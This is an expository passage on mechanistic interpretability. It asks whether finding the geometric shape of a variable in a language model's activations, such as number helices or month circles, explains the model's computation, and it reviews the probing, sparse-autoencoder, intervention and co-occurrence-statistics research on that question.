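# Representation geometry and computation in neural networks: does knowing where a variable is encoded explain what the model does with it?

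## What it means to locate a variable and what it means to explain a computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers the network computes between input and output, and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. In language models, they have repeatedly found that the internal states for a quantity lie along a regular shape. Integers lie on a helix, weekdays on a circle, and the years of the twentieth century along a winding curve.

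A finding of that kind locates a variable by identifying where in the network it is encoded and in what form. To explain a computation, a researcher must also show which parts of the network use the variable and what they do with it. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, argues for studying the shapes of representations because computation consumes and produces representations. Nobody could fully work out how a laptop sorts a list, for example, without knowing what bits are. But the essay counts representation as only half of the picture. Knowing how the laptop stores a list is not enough to tell whether a program sorts the list or prints it.

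### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Most large language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing them that later interpretability work has widely adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It is the plain sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have written at that position. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. With h_l for the stream after layer l,

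h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l comes from the layer's attention heads and m_l from its MLP (feed-forward) neurons. An activation, here and below, is the vector at one layer and one position. After the last layer a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At position i, a head scores each position j up to and including i as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual streams at those positions and W_QK, the QK matrix, is the product of the head's query and key weights. These scores are normalised to sum to one and then set how much the head copies from each position. Separate weights determine what it copies and where in the stream it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes for a head, while the stream of a large model can have tens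 of thousands.

Each MLP neuron operates at one token position. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its output weights back into the stream. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, use gated neurons, which take two dot products, pass one through the nonlinear function, and multiply the result by the other.

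The stream's axes are arbitrary, since rotating every vector in the stream and every matrix that touches it would leave the outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions and subspaces more than for single entries of the vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes components from features. Components are the heads and neurons where computation happens, and a feature is a direction in the stream.

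### Directions and curves

The simplest account of what the stream contains is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

h(x) ≈ Σ_j ρ_j(x) w_j

where w_j is a fixed direction for concept j ("is written in French", say) and ρ_j(x) is how strongly the input x has that property. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that his group's earlier wording ran two claims together: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features add to one another and scale with intensity. Olah takes adding and scaling to be the deeper property. Most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but not easily to features that fail to add.

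Dates, colours and numbers need several dimensions. In the version used in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), each feature has its own subspace, and the direction within it changes continuously with the feature's value. The directions trace a curve if the values span an interval and a closed loop if they are cyclic, and this curve or loop is called the representation manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for a curve. Its ambient dimension is the dimension of the space that contains it. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the order of the years along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation of 0.97.

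A representation's ambient dimension can be much higher than its intrinsic dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. The count is a single number, yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 need six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe, a regression that predicts the count from the activation, still reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The probe needs only a direction in which the activations move steadily as the count rises, and a twisting curve can have one. Near-perfect linear decoding therefore does not show that the model represents the variable along a straight line.

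Modell and colleagues argue that the curve bends through extra dimensions because the bends enlarge the set of functions of the encoded value z that a later component could obtain with one matrix multiplication. If later layers need only z itself, a gentle arc is enough. If they also need z² and z³, each function needs its own dimension, and the curve has to bend through all of them. A component's weights determine which of these functions it actually obtains.

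### One helix and several readers

A worked example shows how much this leaves open. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activations for integers in three mid-sized models with a generalised helix: one coordinate that grows in proportion to the number, plus circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keep only the line and the circle of period 10, and the number n sits at

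h(n) = (n/10, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

so that

h(17) = (1.7, −0.309, −0.951)
h(23) = (2.3, −0.309, 0.951)

A component with weights (1, 0, 0) receives 1.7 for 17 and 2.3 for 23, and the sign of the difference shows that 23 is larger. This comparison works for any pair of integers. The component is poorly suited to finding the last digit, though. The value 1.7 determines the digit 7, but extracting it requires a function that rises and drops back once every ten integers, which no linear function does.

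A component that reads only the other two coordinates receives a point on a circle. The point lies at 252 degrees for 17 and at 108 degrees for 23. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so the last digits are 7 and 3. The component can find the last digit by computing a linear score for each candidate digit d, equal to cos(36°d) times the second coordinate plus sin(36°d) times the third, and choosing the digit with the highest score. The score equals cos(36°(n − d)), which is 1 for the right digit and at most 0.809 for any other. This component cannot compare sizes, since 17 and 27 give it identical inputs. A component with access to the cosine alone could not distinguish 17 from 23, because the angles for 7 and 3 have the same cosine.

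An adder can use the same two coordinates as the digit reader. It multiplies and combines them by the angle-addition formulas, which adds the angles. Here 252 + 108 = 360 degrees, which represents the digit 0, the last digit of 40. The map from n to the helix is the same in all of these cases, so we cannot tell from the shape alone which operation takes place.

If a component reads the residual stream through a matrix W, we can split the activation into h = r + z, where Wz = 0. Then Wh = Wr, so nothing in z can reach the component through W. For that component, only the manifold's image under W matters. A head that reads 128 dimensions of a 3,584-dimensional stream maps at least 3,456 dimensions to zero, and an ungated MLP neuron reduces the whole stream to one number.

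In trained networks the zeros are rarely exact. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) therefore treats the directions that carry little of a matrix's energy as an approximate null space, and scores each coordinate of the stream from 0 (actively read) to 1 (effectively ignored). The ignored part of the activation still has a small effect on everything the component receives, because layer normalisation rescales the stream before each read and the ignored part contributes to the scale factor.

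A small trained model shows that a component can favour one part of a manifold even when its weights discard nothing. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a single attention layer to output the running maximum of a sequence of numbers between 1 and 1,000. They fixed the query and key matrices to the identity, so attention scores were plain inner products of number embeddings. The trained embeddings formed a curved manifold stretched along one main direction. Write a for a number's position along that direction and r for the rest of its embedding. For a query q, the maximum m earns a higher score than a competitor k by

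a_q(a_m − a_k) + r_q · (r_m − r_k)

and the term in a supplied nearly all of the variation in the scores. Attention was comparing positions on a line, more or less, while the rest of the manifold served to say which number had won.

Interventions show that the line component mainly affects selection and the rest of the embedding mainly affects identity, but the separation is incomplete. When the researchers gave one number the line component of a larger number, its selection changed as predicted at 40% of the relevant positions, and the identity of the output changed at under 1%. Swapping everything except the line component changed identity at 92% and selection at under 3%. The 40% is low, given that swapping the whole embedding transferred both almost perfectly, and the shortfall was worst for numbers close together. A probe decoded the number with an R² of 0.981 along a direction about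 78 degrees away from the one that governed selection. This is a toy model, but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Qwen2.5-7B also compares numbers along straight directions, even though it represents them on a curved manifold.

### Decodable, used, explained

Researchers can make three increasingly strong claims about a variable inside a network: that an observer can decode it from the activations, that the model uses it, and that the model uses it by a particular algorithm. They have often treated evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and warns that drawing conclusions from its presence still requires care.

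David Marr's three levels of analysis, from 1982, help to place the strongest claim. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves, which for Marr's example of a cash register is the arithmetic of totals. The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level covers how the hardware carries them out. A manifold supplies the representation part of an algorithmic account but not the process. Researchers disagree about which level such work belongs to. Ku and colleagues list the analysis of representational geometry under implementation, whereas the Qwen study presents its own geometric account as algorithmic.

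Marr's levels sort questions, but the survey by Shi and colleagues is more useful for grading evidence. It distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature, which the right-hand column applies to the helix.

| Level | Claim | What it would take for the helix |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder beats a predictor that ignores the activation | A probe guesses n better than the average does |
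| L2, accessibility | A stated class of decoder recovers the value to a stated accuracy | A linear probe recovers n, or its last digit, on new inputs |
| L3, identification | The activations suffice to recover the feature's own directions | The fitted line and circle match the model's, not some mixture of them |
| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour | The model still adds correctly with the fitted helix in place |
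| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway | Turning the circle by 36 degrees shifts the answer's last digit by one, via the named components |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts internal and behavioural changes it was not fitted to | The adder account predicts the effect of new rotations and of damage to named neurons |

L1 and L2 correspond to "decodable", L4 and L5 to "used", and L6 to "by this algorithm". According to the survey, reaching one level does not necessarily imply the levels before it. For instance, a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

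Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test of the L4 kind. They gave GPT-J an addition prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation on that number with the fitted helix for the correct one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation. Using the helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83. One of the circles has period 100 and the test used numbers from 0 to 99, so the circles alone still determine the number. Removing the line therefore removed little information, and the small drop doesn't show that addition hardly needs the line.

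The gap between L2 and L5 can be wide. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right candidate in 73.9% of trials where the model had picked the wrong one. In a case closer to the helix, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) decoded the last digit of a count with 61% to 85% accuracy in three recent open models, well above a chance ceiling of about 20%. Intervening on the digit and period-10 features mostly did not change the answers, with a partial exception in one model. Where the digit code was strongest, the paper attributes the null result to location, because those sites come before the layer that consolidates the count. The result is therefore evidence that the models don't use the digit code at those sites, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network.

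Analysing a probe in more detail does not show what the model does with the variable. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a true/false probe into smaller features and found that the features best aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour. They had to intervene to find the features that do.

Even a successful intervention may not reveal the algorithm a network uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the output) from causal role (what the component does). When researchers disable attention heads, for example, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's contribution with the network's response to losing it. They propose stating the hypothesized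 operation in advance and deriving from it what should change, where, and what should stay the same.

The helix gives an example of such a prediction. A model could get the last digit of 17 + 23 right by adding angles, or by reading off the digits 7 and 3 and looking up their sum in a stored table. If the circle for 17 is rotated by 36 degrees, or one digit, both methods should give 1. If it is rotated by only 10 degrees, adding angles should shift the output by 10 degrees, while the lookup, which rounds to the nearest digit first, should still give exactly 0.

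## How manifolds are found in activations, and what the methods miss

Most reports of a curve in a model's activations come from one procedure, which starts with a variable the researcher has already chosen. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) applies this procedure, with mixed results, to several variables, including bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, and the row and column of a table.

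### From labelled activations to a curve

The researcher runs the model on text where the value of the variable is known at each token, and stores the residual stream at one layer. Bassi and Tomar used 4,000 activations to fit their probes and 1,000 to test them. They also averaged the activations that share a value v:

h̄_v = (1/|S_v|) Σ_{i ∈ S_v} h_i

where S_v is the set of tokens with that value. Two tokens at the same indentation level differ in wording, position and much else, and averaging cancels most of what is unrelated to indentation. PCA then finds the directions along which the averages differ most. Plotting the averages in those directions, in order of v, produces the arcs and circles that appear in papers.

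To go beyond a picture, the researcher picks some functions of v and looks for vectors c that make

h̄_v ≈ c_0 + g_1(v) c_1 + … + g_k(v) c_k

as close as possible. For weekdays numbered 0 to 6, a circle uses cos(2πv/7) and sin(2πv/7). The number of functions matters here. Six functions and a constant can reproduce any seven averages exactly, so circles of period 7, 7/2 and 7/3 together would fit seven random points. The claim that weekdays lie on a circle depends on the first pair explaining most of the variance by itself.

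A probe runs the regression in the other direction, predicting the variable from the activation. As with the character counts, we can infer little about the curve's shape from a high score. Bassi and Tomar report both measurements for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, and the ranges below cover all three models.

| Variable | Best probe score on new tokens | Components for 90% of variance in the averages |
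|---|---|---|
| Table column (0–8) | 98% to nearly 100% | 1 |
| Indentation (0–5) | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Table row (0–14) | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Bracket depth (0–10) | 53–57% | 1 |
| Order of magnitude of a number (0–8) | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bracket depth has one of the simplest geometries in the table but a poor probe score on held-out tokens. This can happen when the averages lie near a line but individual tokens scatter widely around them. It is also doubtful that the averages form a line. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and depth 0 stands apart, and a single outlying average is enough to give the first component most of the variance. The probe scored at least 99% on the tokens used to fit it, so only the held-out tokens revealed its poor performance.

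To check that the top three PCA directions hold the information, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's components along those directions with the components from a token with a different label. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, probe accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while doing the same along three random directions changed almost nothing. The drop is less informative than it looks, because they had chosen directions along which the averages differ, and they measured the effect on a probe, not on the model's output, as they acknowledge.

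Bassi and Tomar also passed the averages through each attention head's query weights and compared the distances between averages before and after. Some heads in Qwen3-4B strongly rearranged the indentation averages but kept the levels in order, much as heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do with character counts. The rearrangement was almost as strong for orders of magnitude, but it did not keep them in sequence. The averages for bracket depth hardly changed in any model. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to depth being readable from the token itself, which is hard to accept as a general explanation because an opening bracket is the same token at depth 1 and depth 5.

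### Many features for one curve

Sparse autoencoders do not need labels. An SAE rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Its encoder computes the weights z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and its decoder returns zD, a sum of the rows of D. Training minimises

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

where R(z) penalises the use of many directions at once.

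*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy experiment in which SAEs were trained on points spread evenly around a circle. With a dictionary of two directions, the SAE had to use both on every point. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active on each point, which cut the sparsity penalty from 1.93 to about 1.27. The penalty therefore favours more features, each covering an arc, even though two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a circle.

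Features for neighbouring arcs have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary features by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the reconstructions. They sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half by eye. In three groups, the reconstructions formed circles, with the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 groups and again found circles for the days and months, with "winter" falling between December and January.

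Two unrelated one-dimensional features would also fill a plane, so the researchers needed a definition of a feature that is genuinely multidimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a,b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
- The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that never overlap, and b is constant in one of them. Separate features for dog breeds, only one of which is active at a time, would qualify.

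A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits its coordinates into independent groups or sets some of them to zero for a sizeable share of its points. The circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other at every rotation, and no line contains a sizeable share of its points.

Real activations meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored each group on both. One score is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points within a narrow band around some line. GPT-2's weekday group scored 0.95 bits and 47.5%. On the combined scores, the weekday, year and month groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. The researchers were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups. The definition covers only how activations are distributed,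 so the researchers had to test separately whether the model uses the circle.

### Interventions on the weekday and month circles

The researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. At the token for the starting day, they took the top five principal components and fitted a linear map from them to the circle, so that day α landed near (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). They then moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average over all prompts. After this change, only the position on the circle could identify the day at that token and layer.

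Their measure was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative value means the new answer now has the higher logit. For weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58. In early layers of both models, moving the point had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Moving the point usually had a larger effect than replacing only the five principal components. This is good evidence that later computation uses the circle to identify the starting day.

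It is weaker evidence about how the model adds. In layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the point across a grid of angles and radii and recorded the day with the highest logit. The answer depended mainly on the angle, with a sector for each day. A model that adds by rotating the angle would produce these sectors, but so would one that uses a lookup table, because recording only the top-scoring day rounds the result either way. In layer 30, phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell part of the way towards Tuesday, so positions between the days are meaningful, but the researchers did not test whether the model uses these positions when it adds.

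The interventions also stop before the addition happens. Attention heads copy the starting day to the final token in layers 15 to 17, after which changing the original token has little effect. MLP layers at the final token then appear to compute the answer, but the top principal components there show no circle for it. The circle appeared only after the researchers subtracted what a regression could predict from the starting day and the number of days separately. At layer 25 of Mistral, those separate terms explained 81.9% of the variance, and adding a circle for the answer raised this to 91.2%.

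They suggest that the model may be adding angles. But they didn't intervene on the answer circle, and a model that looked up stored answers would produce the same evidence if its seven outputs lay on a circle. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B examined the addition itself.

### How well autoencoders recover a manifold

Engels and colleagues could not tell whether language models contain few such shapes or their method had missed most of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to suspect the method. It distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features, no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension, reconstructs every point. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and features are rarely active together. In dilution, which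 lies between the two, the SAE uses more features than necessary, and the stretches they cover partly overlap.

One experiment tested when SAEs capture, shatter or dilute manifolds. It used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, added together a few at a time in 128 dimensions. The SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features per input. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer and became diluted when it could use more.

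In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs captured manifolds in a diluted form, with each manifold spread over many features. Averaged over five common types of SAE, reconstructions of known manifolds at layer 19 kept improving as the researchers added features well beyond the number of ambient dimensions. On the manifold of calendar years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, and others followed the decade. Someone reading these features one by one could describe each correctly without noticing the curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same work, gives a similar example for temperature, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the manifold and a feature for extreme heat covers the other.

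Putting the features back together is difficult. Grouping by cosine similarity works if neighbouring features are close enough to form a chain. On a flat circle, six evenly spaced directions would just meet the cutoff of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral, since cos 60° = 0.5, but wider gaps would break the chain. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for days, colours and temperature, and cosine similarity failed to separate the three sets.

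Two measures of joint activity did best. One was the probability that a feature is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, a type of model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or separately after accounting for all the others. A strong tendency to be active separately also counts as a link, because features that cover different parts of one curve tend to exclude each other. The test used only nine features, but the Ising method also worked on a full dictionary. Without labels, it recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

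Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping as a workaround until there are tools that treat a curved shape as the basic unit. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) made an early attempt at such a tool in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Their features are quadratic functions of the activation, and combinations of these features can describe cones and other curved surfaces directly.

### Periodic structure that a probe cannot read

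For numbers, researchers often skip the fitting and apply a Fourier transform to the sequence of embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(999). They treat a spike at period 10, meaning much more power there than at nearby periods, as a sign that the model represents the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and set of word embeddings they examined. They found the same spikes in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

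They then trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens and fitted linear probes for n mod 10. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy. A transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance despite having more power at period 10 than the transformer.

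For example, suppose the embedding of n is a single number, cos(2πn/10) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The Fourier transform combines the embeddings of all 1,000 numbers, so it shows a tall spike at period 10, with a power of about 250 compared with about 9 from noise at other periods. But in any single embedding, the signal never exceeds 1 and is small relative to the noise, so the best guess at the last digit would be right about 13% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

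Fu and colleagues prove a general version. They sort the numbers into classes by n mod T and show that the total power at period T and its harmonics equals the number of embeddings times the spread of the class averages. That power doesn't limit how far the members of a class scatter around their average, and a probe depends on the ratio of the spread to this scatter. In its best direction, the LSTM's ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections like a transformer's raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 39.

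When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the transformer's spikes remained but its probe performed at chance. A spike may therefore reflect only how common each number is. When they instead swapped in number sequences from other documents, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, κ fell from 85 to 29.

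This does not undermine the helix found in larger models. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and all scored above 98 for n mod 2, 5 and 10. But the spike alone was never good evidence. They describe their stronger category, linearly separable classes, as functional structure, but a linear probe establishes only that the digit is accessible. In a follow-up, the original transformer learned addition faster than the one trained on randomised numbers. Randomising also removes everything else the text teaches about numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separability.

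### Variables that carry little variance

Researchers who look only at the top principal components assume that important variables account for much of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which this assumption fails. A small network learned to classify two independent properties of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on new inputs, using a linear classifier on its last hidden layer for each. In that layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one.

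Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Representational similarity analysis checks whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks that could not do those tasks.

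Simple properties take up more of the variance in a network's activations than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear function in several ways that are not equivalent, which spreads the variance over more directions. The bias toward simple properties also appears in transformers and convolutional networks.

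Averaging activations by value helps somewhat, because it removes most of the variance unrelated to the chosen variable, but it cannot help with a variable that nobody thought to label. SAEs can also miss variables that account for little variance, because they are trained to reconstruct as much variance as possible. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance, roughly the minimum that Bhalla and colleagues accepted, could completely omit a variable that accounts for 5%. Similarly, in Mistral, a real language model, the top principal components did not show the weekday that the model was computing as its answer. Lampinen and colleagues add that interventions do not fully solve this problem. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so a successful intervention confirms the variable they found but does not show whether they missed others.

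### What observation alone can establish

GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing. A clear circle therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. The lack of a visible shape also doesn't prove that a variable is absent. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data so that every intermediate result is correct but unreadable without the key. It is too slow for many practical uses, and similar inefficiency may partly explain why trained networks tend to use more readable codes.

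Within those limits, observation can establish that a given kind of decoder recovers a variable on the inputs sampled, and it can help researchers choose where to intervene. The second use can work well. When Engels and colleagues repeated their Mistral intervention in the plane they had found by clustering SAE features, the average logit difference at layer 8 was −2.01, fairly close to the −2.58 from the probe fitted to the task's own activations. When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the one based on the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the other gave 0.03. Clustering features learned from general text had found a plane, within a 4,096-dimensional space, that the model uses for the starting day.

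## What theory says about where geometry comes from and whether it fixes the computation

GPT-2 cannot add months, so its circle of months must come from something other than month arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace such shapes to the training text. They prove that, for the simplest kind of language model, counts of how often words appear near each other are enough to produce circles and curves. They then find the predicted shapes in a larger model.

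### From word counts to a circle

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn a fixed vector for each word, using only how often pairs of words occur close together. Write P_i for the frequency of word i and P_ij for the frequency with which i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between the two words as

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

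This value is zero when the pair occurs as often as chance predicts and positive when it occurs more often. Training a model like word2vec is approximately equivalent to finding word vectors whose dot products reproduce M. One solution uses the eigenvectors of M, the vectors that M multiplies by a number called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

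January and February co-occur about as often as November and December do. If the association between any two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the matrix of associations is the row above it shifted by one place. This makes the matrix circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes, here sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in a year.

An example with four seasons shows how this makes a circle. Each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season.

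| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 2, 2), so the first eigenvalue is 2. The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0. Scaling each eigenvector to length one and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates of the seasons:

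winter = (0.71, 0.71, 0)

spring = (0.71, 0, 0.71)

summer = (0.71, −0.71, 0)

autumn = (0.71, 0, −0.71)

The dot products match the table, with 0.5 for winter and spring and 0 for winter and summer. The first coordinate is the same for every season, so it drops out of PCA. The other two coordinates place the seasons a quarter turn apart on a circle.

The seasons lie on a circle because the second and third eigenvalues are equal. They must be equal because shifting every season forward by one leaves the matrix unchanged and turns one eigenvector into the other. If the association between winter and summer were 0.2 while the one between spring and autumn stayed at 0, the two eigenvalues would be 0.8 and 1, and the seasons would lie on an ellipse.

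Twelve months give five such pairs of sines and cosines. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. The top two components therefore show a circle with one turn per year. The next component adds a wave with two cycles per year, which bends the circle into a saddle. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves appear as ripples along it. (The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku explains ripples differently, as an efficient way to pack many values into a few dimensions.)

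The same mathematics explains why linear probes succeed. A weighted sum of the slow waves approximates a straight line, so a probe can recover the year from the top r components with a squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/r. Word counts alone can therefore be enough for a probe to score highly on dates or years.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on embeddings computed from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, and the shapes agreed well. The departures had identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because a disproportionate number of articles discuss them. "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moved back onto the circle over the layers when the prompt made clear that it was a month, which cannot happen in a model with one fixed vector per word. The theory also predicts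 the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute scale. They attribute the error in scale to the simplifying assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, which real text violates.

### When the months' own statistics are missing

The circle of months does not depend on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and recomputed the embeddings in 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original associations.

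They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting those sentences would remove slightly more than editing the matrix does, because it would also remove some of the evidence that links months to other words. Those links preserve the circle. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. If the time of year influences many words, it creates large eigenvalues in the full matrix, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects them. The limit of 1,000 dimensions also helps preserve the circle, because a compressed model keeps only the strongest patterns in the vocabulary. With one dimension per word, the embeddings could reproduce the erased entries faithfully.

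A smaller test supports this explanation. The circle reappeared when the test included only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the associations between months still set to zero. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar explanation from a different model. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. The months again formed a circle. When words are correlated, overlap between their directions can help the network reconstruct them, so that "December" contributes to reconstructing "Christmas". The standard account of compressed features treats overlap as noise that the network has to suppress.

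Their experiments also show that the statistics alone do not determine the shape. They gave autoencoders twelve artificial features with circular correlations and varied the size of the compressed layer. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU in its decoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs instead and relied on the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, the features had separate directions, all perpendicular to each other. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the arrangement that follows the correlations because it needs smaller weights. Predicting the geometry therefore requires accounting for the layer's width and the training penalties as well as the text.

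### Chords and stars

The result for months is a special case of one in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026), which applies to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of moves that one can combine and undo. For months, the moves are shifts along the calendar. If every move in the group leaves the association between words unchanged, the coordinates of the word embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, the basic patterns that replace sines and cosines when the symmetry isn't a shift.

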